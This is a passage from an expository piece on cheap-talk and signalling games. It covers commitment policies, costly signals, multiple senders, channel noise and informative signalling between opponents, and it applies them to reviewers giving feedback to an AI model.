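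Sreenivas and Larson instead let the professor commit to a policy in advance. The professor's best policy is to recommend all the strong students and half of the weak ones. Two thirds of the students then get jobs, and the recruiter gains nothing on average. The recommendations convey 0.25 of a possible 0.92 bits. Simulated learners came close to this result using two opposite codes. In one, a recommendation marked the students worth hiring, and in the other, the lack of one did.

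The researchers then let the professor demand a share of the recruiter's gains. A large enough share makes full honesty the professor's best policy, but how large it must be depends on how much their interests differ. Here, when the recruiter hires a weak student, the professor gains 1 and the recruiter loses 1, so a professor with a share $c$ still gains $1-c$. This incentive to lie disappears only when the professor takes all of the recruiter's gains ($c=1$). In their experiments, the sender also took much of the receiver's surplus.

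Costly signals are another possibility. Any applicant can tell an employer that they are a good worker, so the words convey nothing, but a college degree can be informative if it is easier for good workers to get. A company could similarly give each rater ten "strong preference" votes a month, so that using one on a mild preference leaves one fewer for something important. But a rater with eleven serious complaints couldn't report them all. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends Crawford and Sobel's model with a second channel on which misreporting carries a penalty. As that penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk, so a small penalty probably wouldn't raise the limit by much.

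The company can also promise to adopt whatever level of detail the reviewer asks for. The reviewer then asks for $t + 0.05$ (or for 1, near the top of the scale) and has no reason to exaggerate further. The company's squared error is at most 0.0025, compared with an average of 0.016 under the three-interval code. The company also learns almost exactly what customers want, since it can subtract 0.05 from the request. But it must still adopt the level requested, because a reviewer who expected the subtraction would add more than 0.05. A company that retrains its models every few months may find such a promise hard to keep.

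When the reviewer and the assistant want different things, a fixed decoder has an advantage that it lacks when their goals match. An assistant that keeps relearning what a biased reviewer's numbers mean can end up distinguishing only three messages, while one that takes every number at face value gets nearly the whole scale, slightly shifted. The fixed rule must still be a suitable one. With several raters, each has a reason to exaggerate if the assistant commits to averaging their reports, but not if it commits to using the median.

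Consulting several people can help if their biases differ. The reviewer who wants extra detail is most precise about low levels of detail, while one who wants less would be most precise about high levels. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, extends Crawford and Sobel's model to several senders and concludes that the best people to consult have small and opposite biases. If the equilibrium also has to hold under uncertainty about how accurately each sender observed the state, reports still indicate only intervals and never fully reveal the state.

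Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found in *Noisy talk* that, with the payoffs used here, a small enough amount of noise in the channel can make the players better off on average at almost every level of bias. A company that can't be sure a report arrived intact reacts to it less strongly, which changes what the reviewer could gain by exaggerating.

### Signals between opponents

The reviewer and the company at least agree that a higher $t$ calls for more detail. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2024) drop this assumption too in *When Can Communication Be Informative?* They show that signals can be informative even when the sender and the receiver rank every act in opposite order. Each cell of their example lists the sender's payoff first.

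| State | Probability | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 25% | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |

The sender presses the circle in state 1, the square in state 3, and either button with equal probability in state 2. The receiver chooses the middle act after seeing the square, and tosses a coin between left and right after seeing the circle. The coin toss is worth 2 to each player in every state, while the middle act is worth 1 to both in state 1, 2 in state 2 and 3 in state 3. The sender is therefore willing to reveal when the middle act is better than the coin toss, even though the two players disagree about everything else.

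The signal conveys half a bit out of 1.5, and each player averages 2.25, compared with 2 if the receiver ignores the buttons. (Kamada and Siththaranjan's draft gives 11/4, but the payoffs in their table average 9/4.)

Such cases need more than two acts. If the receiver can only accept or refuse, signals can be informative only if both sides prefer acceptance in one state and refusal in another. Even then, the payoffs may prevent informative signaling unless the two sides agree in every state. With just two states and completely opposed rankings, the receiver never gains from listening.

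When the rankings are completely opposed, an informative equilibrium also requires the receiver to choose at random after some signal. This may be hard to learn, as it was for most of the gradient methods that Sahitaj and colleagues tested.
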